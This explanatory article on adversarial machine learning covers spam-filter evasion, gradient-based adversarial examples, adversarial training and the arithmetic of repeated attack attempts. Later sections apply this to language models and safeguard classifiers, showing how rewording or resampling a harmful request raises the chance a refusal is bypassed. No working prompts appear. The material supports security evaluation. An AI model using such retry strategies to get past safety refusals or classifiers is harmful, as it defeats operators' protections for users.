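# Persistent attacks on machine-learning classifiers: small perturbations, repeated queries and how safety evaluations count them

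## Classifiers, queries and the persistent attacker

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. A spam filter sorts email into spam and legitimate mail, a malware scanner sorts files into harmful and harmless ones, and an image classifier names the object in each picture. A machine-learning classifier learns its sorting rule from examples. A *deployed classifier* is a model in service whose answers outsiders can observe. Some of those outsiders will want it to answer wrongly. A spammer, for instance, needs a sales message to reach the inbox. If the filter blocks it, the spammer can keep changing a few words and resending it.

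Researchers call the study of such contests adversarial machine learning, and it began with spam. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) treated filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer who edits messages to defeat it. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that changes to an image too small for a person to notice could make a deep neural network, the many-layered kind of model behind modern image recognition, name the wrong object. They called the altered images *adversarial examples*. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) complain that many later researchers mistook this discovery for the start of the field and rediscovered things that people working on spam already knew.

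### From a score to a decision

A spam filter typically computes a score for each message and compares it with a threshold. In an example from Google's teaching page *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, the score is a probability, and two emails score 0.99 and 0.51. The filter sends both to the spam folder if the threshold is 0.5, but only the first if it is 0.95.

The filter that Dalvi and colleagues attacked, a naive Bayes classifier, shows where a score can come from. The model starts from the general odds that a message is spam and adjusts them for each word on its list, according to how much more often spam contains that word than legitimate mail does. ("Naive" refers to the assumption that, within each class, words turn up independently of one another.) In logarithms the adjustments simply add up:

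$$\text{score}(x) = \log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legitimate})} + \sum_i \log\frac{P(x_i \mid \text{spam})}{P(x_i \mid \text{legitimate})}$$

Here $x_i$ records whether word $i$ is present in message $x$. The filter blocks the message if the score exceeds a threshold $t$. A word like "free" raises the score, and a word that mostly occurs in legitimate messages lowers it. To get a blocked message through, the spammer's edits have to remove the gap, $\text{score}(x) - t$. The *decision boundary* is the set of inputs where this gap is zero, and the classifier's answer switches from one class to another there.

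The filter can make two kinds of error. A *false positive* is a legitimate message that it blocks, and a *false negative* is a spam message that it lets through. Raising the threshold makes the filter block less mail of both kinds, so false positives fall and false negatives rise. Lowering it does the reverse. If the scores of legitimate mail and spam overlap, no threshold eliminates both kinds of error.

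Dalvi and colleagues measured this trade-off on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. The filter gained one point for each correct decision, lost one point for each spam message it missed, and took a penalty of 10, 100 or 1,000 points for each legitimate message it blocked. With those values, the best policy is to block only when the odds of spam exceed (1 + penalty)/2, which gives the thresholds in the second column.

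| Penalty for blocking a legitimate message | Filter blocks when the probability of spam exceeds | Spam let through (of 481) | Legitimate mail blocked (of 2,412) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 85% | 94 | 2 |
| 100 | 98% | 124 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 165 | 1 |

An operator who badly wants to avoid false positives has to accept more missed spam, here a third of all spam at the strictest penalty compared with a fifth at the mildest. The penalty also influenced which words the filter used, so the threshold was probably not the only difference between the rows.

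These counts are all for spammers who do not react. Dalvi and colleagues then simulated a spammer who reacts, knows the filter completely and can add up to 20 words to each message, starting with the most useful. All 481 spam messages got through at all three settings. One added word can be enough. Suppose a message has odds of 20 to 1 in favour of spam, and the filter blocks anything above 5.5 to 1. A word that divides the odds by four brings them down to 5 to 1, and the message passes.

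Dalvi and colleagues built a second filter that anticipated this spammer, and it brought the missed spam back down to 93, 123 and 164 messages. That recovery depends on the spammer behaving as the filter's designers predicted. When the two sides took turns responding to each other, the word-adding contest never settled. Words that had worked for the spammer stopped working, fell out of use, and then worked again.

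### Measuring the change and counting the attempts

The spammer's added words are a *perturbation*, a change to an input that leaves its meaning to a person the same. Anyone who reads the message still sees the sales pitch. Biggio and Roli point out that the corresponding condition for malware is that the altered program still does its damage.

Changes to an image can be measured more exactly, because an image is a list of numbers and mathematics has standard measures, called norms, for the size of a change to such a list. If an attacker changes three pixels with brightness 120, 64 and 200, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, to 122, 63 and 202, the change is (2, −1, 2).

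- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change, ignoring its sign: 2.
- The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the old and new values: √(2² + 1² + 2²) = √9 = 3.

If the attacker had instead raised only the first pixel, by 3, the ℓ2 norm would still be 3, but the ℓ∞ norm would have risen from 2 to 3. A limit on the ℓ∞ norm therefore lets an attacker change every pixel slightly, while a limit on the ℓ2 norm allows a large change to one pixel if the others barely change.

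The *perturbation budget*, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make, measured by a stated norm. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) uses the usual formal definition, in which an input $x$ is an adversarial example for a clean input $x_0$ if $\|x - x_0\| \le \varepsilon$ and the classifier assigns the two different classes. A value of ε can be interpreted only with its norm and scale. Many papers rescale brightness from 0–255 to 0–1, which turns a change of 2 into one of about 0.008. Text has no equally natural measure of change. Dalvi and colleagues counted added words in one experiment and added characters in another. With a limit of 200 characters, 477 of the 481 spam messages still got through. Neither count captures how odd the result looks to a reader.

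An attacker's budget limits both the size of the perturbation and the number of tries. A *query* is one input sent to the classifier and the answer received, and the *query budget* is the number of queries an attacker can make before giving up or being stopped by the operator. Under the definition Fu and colleagues use, an attack succeeds only if it finds an adversarial example within both limits.

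A *goal* is one thing the attacker wants, such as a wrong label for one image or an answer to one harmful request. The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of goals the attacker achieves under stated conditions, and *ASR@k* is the share achieved at least once within k attempts. Suppose a spammer has 100 different messages to deliver and tries up to ten versions of each, stopping when one gets through. If three messages get through on the first version and twenty have got through by the tenth, ASR@1 is 3% and ASR@10 is 20%. The filter has still blocked more than 97% of the versions sent, and its operator could truthfully report that figure. How quickly ASR@k rises with k depends on how much the attempts differ from one another and how much the goals do.

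### What the attacker can see

The value of a query depends on what comes back, and here attackers fall into four levels of access.

At the highest level, the attacker has the full model, including its learned parameters. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), calls this a white-box attack. The attacker can work out privately which change moves the score most and may send the deployed classifier nothing until the input is finished. Dalvi and colleagues assumed their spammer had this access. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called the assumption unrealistic and asked how an outsider could learn enough about a filter to attack it. White-box tests are still useful because they show an operator the worst case.

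At the next level down, the attacker has *score feedback*, meaning answers that include the classifier's confidence. If a change lowers a message's spam score from 0.97 to 0.94, the filter still blocks the message, but the attacker knows that the change helped. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks with scores typically need fewer queries and succeed more often than attacks without them. An operator may also reveal scores by accident. According to NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), Proofpoint's email filter left its scores in email headers, where anyone could collect enough of them to train a copy of the classifier and use it to write emails that scored better.

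With *label-only feedback*, the attacker learns only the chosen class, such as blocked or not blocked, and no longer sees the drop from 0.97 to 0.94. A spammer who opens a mailbox with the same provider gets this kind of feedback, because the test message lands in either the inbox or the spam folder. NIST classes attacks with scores and attacks with labels together as black-box, which obscures how much more an attacker learns from a score than from a label.

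At the lowest level, the attacker gets no feedback, as when a spammer sends a message and never learns whether it got through. Blind guessing may not get far. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, tested spammers who pad their messages with innocent words. According to Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006), random or common words added without feedback were ineffective against a naive Bayes filter. The attacker's better option is *transfer*, which means building a substitute model, finding inputs that defeat it, and hoping they also defeat the real one. This sometimes works. When Szegedy and colleagues tested altered images of handwritten digits made for one model on another, the second model's error rate ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair.

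These levels overlap. Anyone who can collect enough scores or labels can train a substitute and attack it with full access, as in the Proofpoint case. Biggio and Roli observe that even attackers without access to the model know what task it performs, and so can guess what sort of data it was trained on. Attackers also need some idea of what the classifier measures. If a malware detector classifies programs by their behavior when run, padding a program with code that never runs will not change the result, however many versions the attacker submits.

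### Persistence and capability

An attacker therefore draws on four resources: knowledge of the model, skill in designing an attack, feedback from the classifier, and a number of attempts. *Persistence* means relying on the number of attempts. Capability, in contrast with it, means relying on knowledge and skill. (Biggio and Roli use "capability" in another sense, for the data an attacker is able to alter and the constraints on altering it.)

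The simplest form of persistence is the *unguided retry*, a new attempt that ignores the answers to earlier ones. The spammer's tenth rewording would have been the same whatever happened to the first nine. In a *guided search*, each answer helps the attacker choose the next input, for example by keeping only the changes that lowered the score. Both use up queries, but a guided search gains more from each one and usually needs a better method.

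Real attackers often use simple methods. NIST describes a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, the fake websites that collect passwords. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had used techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring images, which require no knowledge of machine learning.

However, unskilled attackers can also go beyond simple tricks. Devising a search algorithm may take an expert, but someone who could never have devised it can run the finished program. The word-adding procedure of Dalvi and colleagues took less than five milliseconds per email, and running it requires no understanding of naive Bayes. The public record of the Proofpoint weakness links to a code repository and to the slides of a talk. Computer crime went through the same change long ago. Biggio and Roli give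 the example of phishing kits, which automatically break into vulnerable websites and hide fake pages there, making large-scale attacks practical for people without skill.

Persistence and capability differ by degree. A person who rewords a message by hand and resends it relies mostly on persistence, while a researcher who invents an *adaptive attack*, one designed against a particular defence, relies mostly on capability. Someone who points a published search program at a new target is in between, supplying the attempts while the program supplies the skill. The threat from unskilled people therefore depends heavily on which tools are already available, what the classifier's answers reveal, and whether the operator limits attempts through measures such as rate limits, bans or *stateful detection*, which compares queries with earlier ones to recognise a search in progress.

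### When the classifier is a language model

From the outside, a chatbot that receives a harmful request makes a two-way decision to comply or refuse, so most of the vocabulary above applies. A rewording that asks for the same thing is a perturbation, an answer to one harmful request is a goal, and a refusal is label-only feedback. An operator can also add a *safeguard classifier*, which checks the model's inputs or outputs and blocks harmful exchanges. Like the spam filter, it has a threshold and makes both kinds of error. Blocking a harmless question is a false positive.

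A spam filter with fixed parameters gives the same message the same score every time, but a language model can refuse a request once and answer it the next time. This is because the model normally composes its reply piece by piece, drawing each piece at random according to probabilities it has computed. Such a request has some chance of passing rather than a fixed side of a decision boundary, so a persistent attacker can try again without perturbing it.

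Success is also harder to recognise with a chatbot than with a spam filter. A spam email succeeds if it reaches the inbox, but a chatbot's reply may be partial, vague or wrong. Someone has to judge whether the reply achieved the attacker's goal, and the reported attack success rate (ASR) will depend on how strict that judgement is.

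## Why a small change can reverse a classifier's decision

A naive Bayes spam filter adds up one number per word, and an image classifier adds up many more. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has three brightness values per pixel, or 150,528 in total, and an attacker can change all of them. Each change can be too small to notice, yet together they can change the score by a large amount.

### The linear case

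The simplest image classifier multiplies each value $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results:

$$\text{score}(x) = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$$

Suppose it answers "cat" when the score is positive and "dog" when it is negative. An attacker has a picture of a cat, wants the answer "dog", and may change each value by at most ε, which is a budget in the ℓ∞ norm. If value $i$ changes by $\eta_i$, the score changes by $\sum_i w_i \eta_i$. To lower the score as far as possible, the attacker subtracts ε from every value with a positive weight and adds ε to every value with a negative weight. Each value then lowers the score by $\varepsilon|w_i|$, and the total drop is

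$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon \|w\|_1$$

If the weights are 0.5, −2 and 1 and ε is 0.1, the attacker's best change is (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1), which lowers the score by 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.35. No other change within the budget lowers it more, because each value already contributes as much as it can. The smallest ε that brings an image to the decision boundary is therefore its score divided by $\|w\|_1$ (ignoring pixels that are already fully black or white and can move in only one direction).

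*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) used this derivation to argue that adversarial examples can arise without the extreme non-linearity of deep networks, which earlier explanations had blamed. A plain weighted sum is also vulnerable if it has enough inputs.

To see how much the number of inputs matters, suppose each of the 150,528 values has a weight of size 0.001, and ε is 0.01 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, or about two and a half steps on the 0–255 scale. The aligned change moves the score by 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 1.5. If the attacker doesn't know the weights and tosses a coin for each value to decide whether to add or subtract ε, most of the contributions cancel. A sum of $n$ random pluses and minuses is typically about $\sqrt{n}$ from zero, and √150,528 ≈ 388, so the score typically moves by 388 × 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.004, or 1/388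 as far as with the aligned change.

The aligned and random changes both alter every value by exactly ε, so they have the same size in the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms, and a person would see a similar faint speckle in both. If the cat picture starts with a score of 1, the aligned change makes the classifier label it a dog by a wide margin, while the random change leaves the score at about 0.996 or 1.004.

Equal weights are the attacker's best case. In general the ratio is $\|w\|_1 / \|w\|_2$, which is about 310 if the weights follow a bell curve and much smaller if most of them are close to zero.

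Goodfellow and colleagues tried the aligned change on a real linear classifier that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s. At an ε of 0.25, a quarter of the brightness range, the change raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. A change of that size is easy to see, but the digits are essentially black ink on white, and people still read them without difficulty.

### The fast gradient sign method

A deep network has no single list of weights that applies to every image. At any particular image, however, it has a *gradient*, a list of numbers that gives how fast some output changes as each input value increases. The output that matters here is the loss, $J(\theta, x, y)$, which measures how wrong a network with parameters $\theta$ is about an image $x$ whose true label is $y$. Training uses a procedure called backpropagation to compute how the loss depends on the parameters. An attacker who has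 the model can use the same procedure to compute how the loss depends on the pixels, and then take one step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

This is the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues. It replaces the weights in the linear attack with the gradient, and the two attacks are identical for the linear classifier of 3s and 7s. For a deep network, the method relies on the signs of the gradient at the original image still mostly holding at a distance of ε, which isn't guaranteed.

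This approach usually worked. On handwritten digits, again with an ε of 0.25, a deep network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, another network misclassified 87.15%. For GoogLeNet, a large image classifier of the time, the paper shows a successful example with an ε of 0.007, about the smallest change an ordinary 8-bit image can store.

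An attacker can do better with *projected gradient descent* (PGD), which takes several smaller steps, recomputing the gradient after each one and clipping any value that has moved more than ε from its original. Both methods need white-box access to compute the gradient, unless the attacker relies on transfer from a substitute model.

### Why the boundary is so close

The linear derivation explains why an aligned change is more effective than a random one of the same size, but not why the boundary is close enough for a small change to cross. Evidence for "cat" can also add up to a high score across 150,528 values. If the cat picture had scored 50 instead of 1, the attacker would have needed an ε of about 0.33, a third of the brightness range, which anyone would notice.

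Researchers still disagree about why such small changes can reverse a trained network's decision. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) review more than a decade of theories in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* and find no consensus.

Goodfellow and colleagues thought that networks are fragile because designers make them behave almost linearly so that they are easier to train. The success of attacks that take a single gradient step supports this. Many networks are made of linear pieces joined together, so one can test the assumption of linearity directly by counting how many pieces a straight line through the input space crosses. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) did this and reports evidence against the assumption. The original image and its altered version lie on different pieces, and the line between them crosses significantly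 more pieces than a line in a random direction does. Salvatore and colleagues add that attacks with many steps work better than single-step attacks, which should not happen if the network were linear over that distance.

This evidence rules out the strict version of the account. It doesn't rule out a looser version, because a score can fall steadily along a line that crosses many pieces, and the one-step attack only needs the gradient's signs to stay mostly right. But the looser version doesn't explain why the starting score is so low.

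**Geometry and ordinary errors.** Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start from a less mysterious failure. Image classifiers make mistakes when someone adds random noise to a picture. Suppose the noise is Gaussian (bell-curve noise, drawn independently for each value) with standard deviation σ, and the classifier gets a fraction μ of the noisy copies wrong. If the boundary is flat, the ℓ2 distance from the clean picture to the nearest error is

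$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction μ of the area to its left. For an error rate of 1% it is −2.33, so with σ = 0.1 the nearest error is 0.23 away. The noisy copies themselves are much further out, at a typical distance of $\sigma\sqrt{n}$. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, which gives 5.54. So a classifier that gets 99% of pictures right at a distance of 5.54 still has an error more than 20 times closer. The reason is the same $\sqrt{n}$ as before: random noise is long, but very little of its length points towards the boundary.

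Deep networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested how well the formula fits them. For each test image, they found the noise level that produced 1% errors, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. On several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, the distance to that error was close to the flat-boundary prediction for most images. (ImageNet is a much larger set of photographs, in a thousand classes.) The fit is not perfect. For one picture of a panda, the formula predicted that the nearest image classified as "miniature poodle" would be at a distance of 0.246. PGD found one at 0.189, but a search for any wrong answer found a different animal at 0.024. A network trained to resist attacks on handwritten digits did not fit the pattern at all, since it became more resistant to small perturbations but not to noise.

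If the formula is roughly right, nearby adversarial examples are no more surprising than a network's mistakes on noisy images. The question is then why networks make those mistakes when people looking at the same images mostly don't.

One possibility is that in high-dimensional space, even rare errors lie close to most inputs. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Spheres*, trained networks to tell which of two concentric spheres a point lies on. In high dimensions, most points were close to an error even when the network got fewer than one point in 10 million wrong, and for this task the only way to move errors significantly further away was to make fewer of them. However, *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) constructed a near-perfect and robust classifier for the same spheres, using distances between data points instead of a standard network. The two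 results are consistent, because the geometric argument only constrains classifiers that make some errors. Together they suggest that the problem lies partly in what standard networks learn.

Photographs are not spread evenly over a sphere but occupy a small, structured part of the space of possible images, which researchers call the data manifold. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the sphere result as a warning, not as proof that robust image classification is impossible. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) used an artificial vision task in which the true boundary between classes was known. Ordinary test errors clustered near that boundary, on images that people also found hard, while adversarial errors turned up almost everywhere. When perturbations had to stay on the data manifold, 90% of the adversarial errors disappeared.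 This is some evidence that most adversarial examples, at least on this task, lie in regions where the network has never seen data. On the spheres, however, errors lay close to correctly classified points even along the manifold.

Salvatore and colleagues offer a newer version of the geometric account. They estimated the dimension of the set of images that a network confidently assigns to a class, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which those images vary. The dimension was over 130,000, out of a possible 150,528, for a standard ImageNet network, compared with about 20 for real photographs of one class. Most of the images in the network's set look like noise to a person, and a set that large comes close to every picture. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those that resisted attacks better had smaller dimensions. But part of this correlation may come from the measurement,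 because the researchers generated their images by altering random noise until the network was confident. A small change is enough for a fragile network, so its images stay about as varied as the original noise and the estimated dimension is high.

**Features that people don't perceive.** Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, propose that the fragile directions contain real information. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, so that $\mathbb{E}[y \cdot f(x)] > 0$. It is robust if it remains useful after an attacker chooses the worst perturbation within the budget. A useful feature that fails this test is *non-robust*. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a classifier will use a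 faint texture as readily as a pair of ears if both predict the label.

One of their experiments tested this with a training set that looks mislabelled to a person. For example, they perturbed an image of a dog slightly until a standard network classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat". A new network trained only on this set still did well on unaltered test images with their correct labels, so the perturbations must have contained something that distinguishes cats from other classes. In a second experiment, they used an attack-resistant network to build a training set that retained mainly robust features. Ordinary training on this set produced a classifier with considerable resistance to attack.

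The account also explains why attacks transfer between networks. Two networks that learn from similar data will probably pick up similar non-robust features, so an attacker who reverses those features for one network tends to reverse them for the other.

This explanation doesn't cover every case. Ilyas and colleagues themselves cite an example of adversarial perturbations that contain no useful features, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", blind spots in one particular set of learned parameters. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the features are, arguing that if they were as good as natural ones, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many perturbations may be less strange than they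 seem. A network might respond to a small part of something a person recognises, such as a cat's whiskers, and an attacker can easily alter such a small part.

These explanations are largely compatible. Near-linear behaviour lets the effects of tiny changes add up, and the large number of input dimensions makes changes aligned with the network's weights far more effective than random ones. Non-robust features are one reason a network has large weights in directions that people ignore.

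The accounts disagree more seriously about the remedy. On the spheres, more accurate classifiers are more robust. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, training for accuracy teaches a network to rely on brittle features, and making it robust means giving some of them up. Attack-resistant networks are usually less accurate on ordinary images, which supports Ilyas and colleagues on this point. Ford and colleagues partly reconcile the accounts. They find that robust training reduces errors in noise even where it increases errors on clean pictures, and the errors in noise are the ones their formula connects to nearby adversarial examples.

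### Adversarial training and its cost

The main way to move the boundary further from real images is *adversarial training*, which means attacking the network throughout its training and teaching it the correct labels for the attacked images. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, give the standard objective:

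$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the network, $L$ is its loss and $\delta$ is the perturbation. The inner part searches for the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss most, usually with a few steps of PGD. The outer part then adjusts the parameters to reduce that loss, and the cycle repeats with new attacks on the updated network. For a linear classifier, the inner part can be solved exactly, and the worst perturbation lowers the correct class's score by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$. Training therefore treats an image as safe only if its score clears the decision boundary by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$.

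In the first experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues, adversarial training cut a network's error rate on digit images altered by the fast gradient sign method from 89.4% to 17.9%. The network's average confidence in its remaining wrong answers was still 81.4%.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tracks the method's progress since then. It measures *robust accuracy*, the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. In July 2026, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 of the leaderboard's adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. The table gives the most robust model in each category.

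| Test images | Norm and ε | Robust accuracy | Same model, unaltered images | Best ordinary model, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

So on ten classes of tiny pictures, with a budget of 8 brightness steps out of 255, the best network on the leaderboard still fails on a quarter of the images. It gets about 6% wrong before any attack, and AutoAttack reverses about a fifth of the rest. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so these figures may lag behind unpublished or unsubmitted work. (*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks the network of Bartoldson and colleagues first on CIFAR-10, with 74%, presumably from an older version of the list.)

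Robust accuracy is also an upper bound, since a stronger attack might succeed where AutoAttack failed. The top four entries in the table all use MeanSparse, a step added after training that removes small variations in a network's internal features. In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) designed an attack specifically against their own method. It lowered a smaller test network's accuracy more than the standard attack did, but part of the improvement from MeanSparse remained.

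The last two columns overstate how much adversarial training reduces ordinary accuracy, because the best ordinary models often have better architectures. When Bunzel compared models with the same or a closely related architecture, the average loss of ordinary accuracy was 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ budget and 8.5 points on ImageNet. For an operator who blocks harmful content, such a loss would mean more false positives and false negatives on everyday traffic.

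Adversarial training also takes more computation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that the usual ten-step inner attack makes each training iteration take nine times as much. They generated 300 million synthetic images to reach 74% accuracy on attacked images, and they project that more computing power and data would raise this slowly until it levelled off at about 90%. In a small human study, people also agreed with the original label on only about 90% of the attacked images, because the attack had changed some pictures enough that the label no longer fitted. Faults in the test therefore explain part of the remaining gap, but less than half.

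The protection is also specific to the kind of change the network saw in training. Ford and colleagues found that an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 55% of images correctly under a severe contrast change, compared with 85% for an ordinary network. Likewise, protection against changes within a fixed limit per pixel doesn't guarantee protection against rotating or shifting the whole picture.

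### Random noise and the value of direction

Adding random noise is an inefficient way to attack a classifier because the noise almost never points in the harmful direction. Training on random noise is a weak defense for the same reason, since it teaches the network little about that direction. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on images with random changes of up to ε, and the networks still got 86% to 90% of fast-gradient-sign images wrong, hardly better than with no protection.

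Repeated random attempts don't help the attacker either, unless the picture is already close to the boundary. In the linear example, a random change would have to move the score about 258 times as far as it typically does to reverse a score of 1. The chance of that is below one in $10^{14{,}000}$. For a picture with a score of 0.003, about one random attempt in five succeeds.

Suppose the attacker guesses the sign of each weight and gets a fraction $p$ of them right. The average change in the score is then $(2p - 1)\,\varepsilon\|w\|_1$. At 51% correct, the score moves about 0.03, nearly eight times as far as a random change typically moves it. At 84% correct, it moves just over 1, which is enough to change the classification from cat to dog, even though the attacker has the wrong sign for some 24,000 of the values. An attacker therefore needs only a rough estimate of the gradient, which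 can come from a substitute model or from the deployed classifier's answers to a series of queries.

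## How success grows when an attacker simply tries again

For a picture very close to the decision boundary, about one random change in five reverses the classifier's answer. An attacker whose first change fails can try another random one. In the simplest case, the chance of success on each attempt is enough to calculate the chance of succeeding within a given number of attempts.

### Independent attempts

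Suppose each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability $p$, and the outcome of one attempt doesn't affect the next. A single attempt fails with probability $1-p$, two in a row fail with probability $(1-p)^2$, and $k$ in a row fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The attacker needs only one success, so the chance of reaching the goal within $k$ attempts is one minus that. If every goal has the same $p$, this is also the expected share of goals achieved:

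$$\text{ASR@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99.4% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

While $k$ is small compared with $1/p$, the chance of success is close to $kp$, so making ten times as many attempts raises it nearly tenfold. With more attempts, the chance rises more slowly as it approaches 100%.

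If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, an attacker needs $1/p$ attempts on average to succeed once. To see why, call this average $W$. The attacker always makes one attempt, and with probability $1-p$ it fails and leaves them where they started, with $W$ attempts to go on average. So $W = 1 + (1-p)W$, which gives $W = 1/p$. An attacker therefore needs 1,000 attempts on average to get past a classifier that blocks 99.9% of attempts. If each attempt cost a tenth of a cent, the attacker would pay about a dollar per success.

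The number of attempts an attacker needs varies a lot around this average. Half of all attackers succeed within about $0.69/p$ attempts, but 37% still haven't succeeded after $1/p$ attempts, and 5% still haven't after $3/p$.

### Where the formula breaks down

The formula overstates the attacker's chances when attempts fail for a shared reason. Suppose a spam filter blocks half of all sending addresses outright and gives each rewording from any other address a 10% chance of getting through. A spammer with a randomly chosen address has a 5% chance on the first attempt. If the spammer keeps using that address, the formula with $p = 0.05$ predicts a 99.4% chance of success within 100 attempts. The true chance is 50%, because all 100 attempts fail if the address is blocked.

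For a deterministic system such as a spam filter, $p$ is either 0 or 1 for an unchanged message, so resending the message wastes a query. If the spammer rewords the message at random before each attempt, $p$ becomes the share of those rewordings that pass, and the formula applies again.

The spammer can succeed sooner than the formula predicts by keeping a list of the wordings they have tried. If exactly one of 100 possible wordings passes, a spammer who picks at random each time needs 100 attempts on average and may need several hundred, while one who never repeats a wording needs 50.5 on average and at most 100.

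Retrying an attack on a language model can give a different result because the attacker changes the request or because the model varies its replies. Suppose that one wording in ten always works and the others never do. An attacker who picks one wording at random and sends it ten times succeeds 10% of the time, while one who sends ten different wordings drawn at random succeeds 65% of the time. Real models are less clear-cut. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, separated the two sources of variation on small open models by drawing up to 300 replies to each of 100 randomly altered versions of a request. Some versions were much more likely to succeed than others, so repeating one version eventually brought diminishing returns.

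Retrying is useless when $p = 0$. A language model can't reveal a fact it never learned, however often someone asks. If a fifth of an attacker's goals are impossible, ASR@k levels off at 80% however large $k$ becomes. A model that samples its replies at random may give every possible reply a nonzero chance, but a chance of one in $10^{30}$ is effectively zero.

The formula also holds only if $p$ stays the same throughout. If an operator bans the attacker or changes the classifier after the first hundred attempts, the formula no longer applies beyond that point.

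### What a test without successes can rule out

An operator who tests a goal $n$ times and never sees the attack succeed might conclude that $p$ is zero. But small values of $p$ also produce runs of failures. The usual approach is to ask how large $p$ could be while still leaving at least a 5% chance of seeing no successes. The limit is the value at which

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

For small $p$, $\log(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, and $\log 0.05$ is almost exactly $-3$, so $p \approx 3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100 failures in 100 attempts, the operator can say with 95% confidence that $p$ is below about 3%. (*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a study of repeated attacks on language models, gives 3.6% as its bound for a case without successes. A two-sided 95% interval for 100 attempts gives that figure, because it leaves only 2.5% for this kind of error.)

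The bound looks reassuring until the attacker makes more attempts than the operator did. If $p$ is at the limit, the attacker's chance of succeeding within $k$ attempts is $1 - 0.05^{k/n}$. For an attacker with 10,000 attempts, this gives:

| Operator's tests, all without success | Upper bound on $p$ | Attacker's chance within 10,000 attempts, at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | almost 100% |
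| 1,000 | 0.3% | almost 100% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 95% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 26% |

To bring the last figure down to 5%, the operator would need about 580,000 tests without a success. The table shows how little the test has ruled out. It doesn't predict that the attacker will succeed, because the true $p$ may be far below the bound or exactly zero. Biroli's longest runs made 10,000 attempts at each of 400 harmful requests, and up to 43 of the requests never succeeded under the stricter ways of judging replies. Even for each of those requests, the rule only shows that $p$ is below about 0.03%.

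Many safety tests try each of 100 goals once instead of trying one goal 100 times. If all 100 attempts fail, the 3% bound applies to the average $p$ across goals of that kind, which is much less useful for predicting the results of repeated attempts. If the average is 3% because every goal has $p = 0.03$, a few hundred attempts at each would achieve nearly all of them. If it is 3% because attempts always succeed on 3% of goals and never on the rest, ASR@10,000 would still be 3%.

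### When some goals are harder than others

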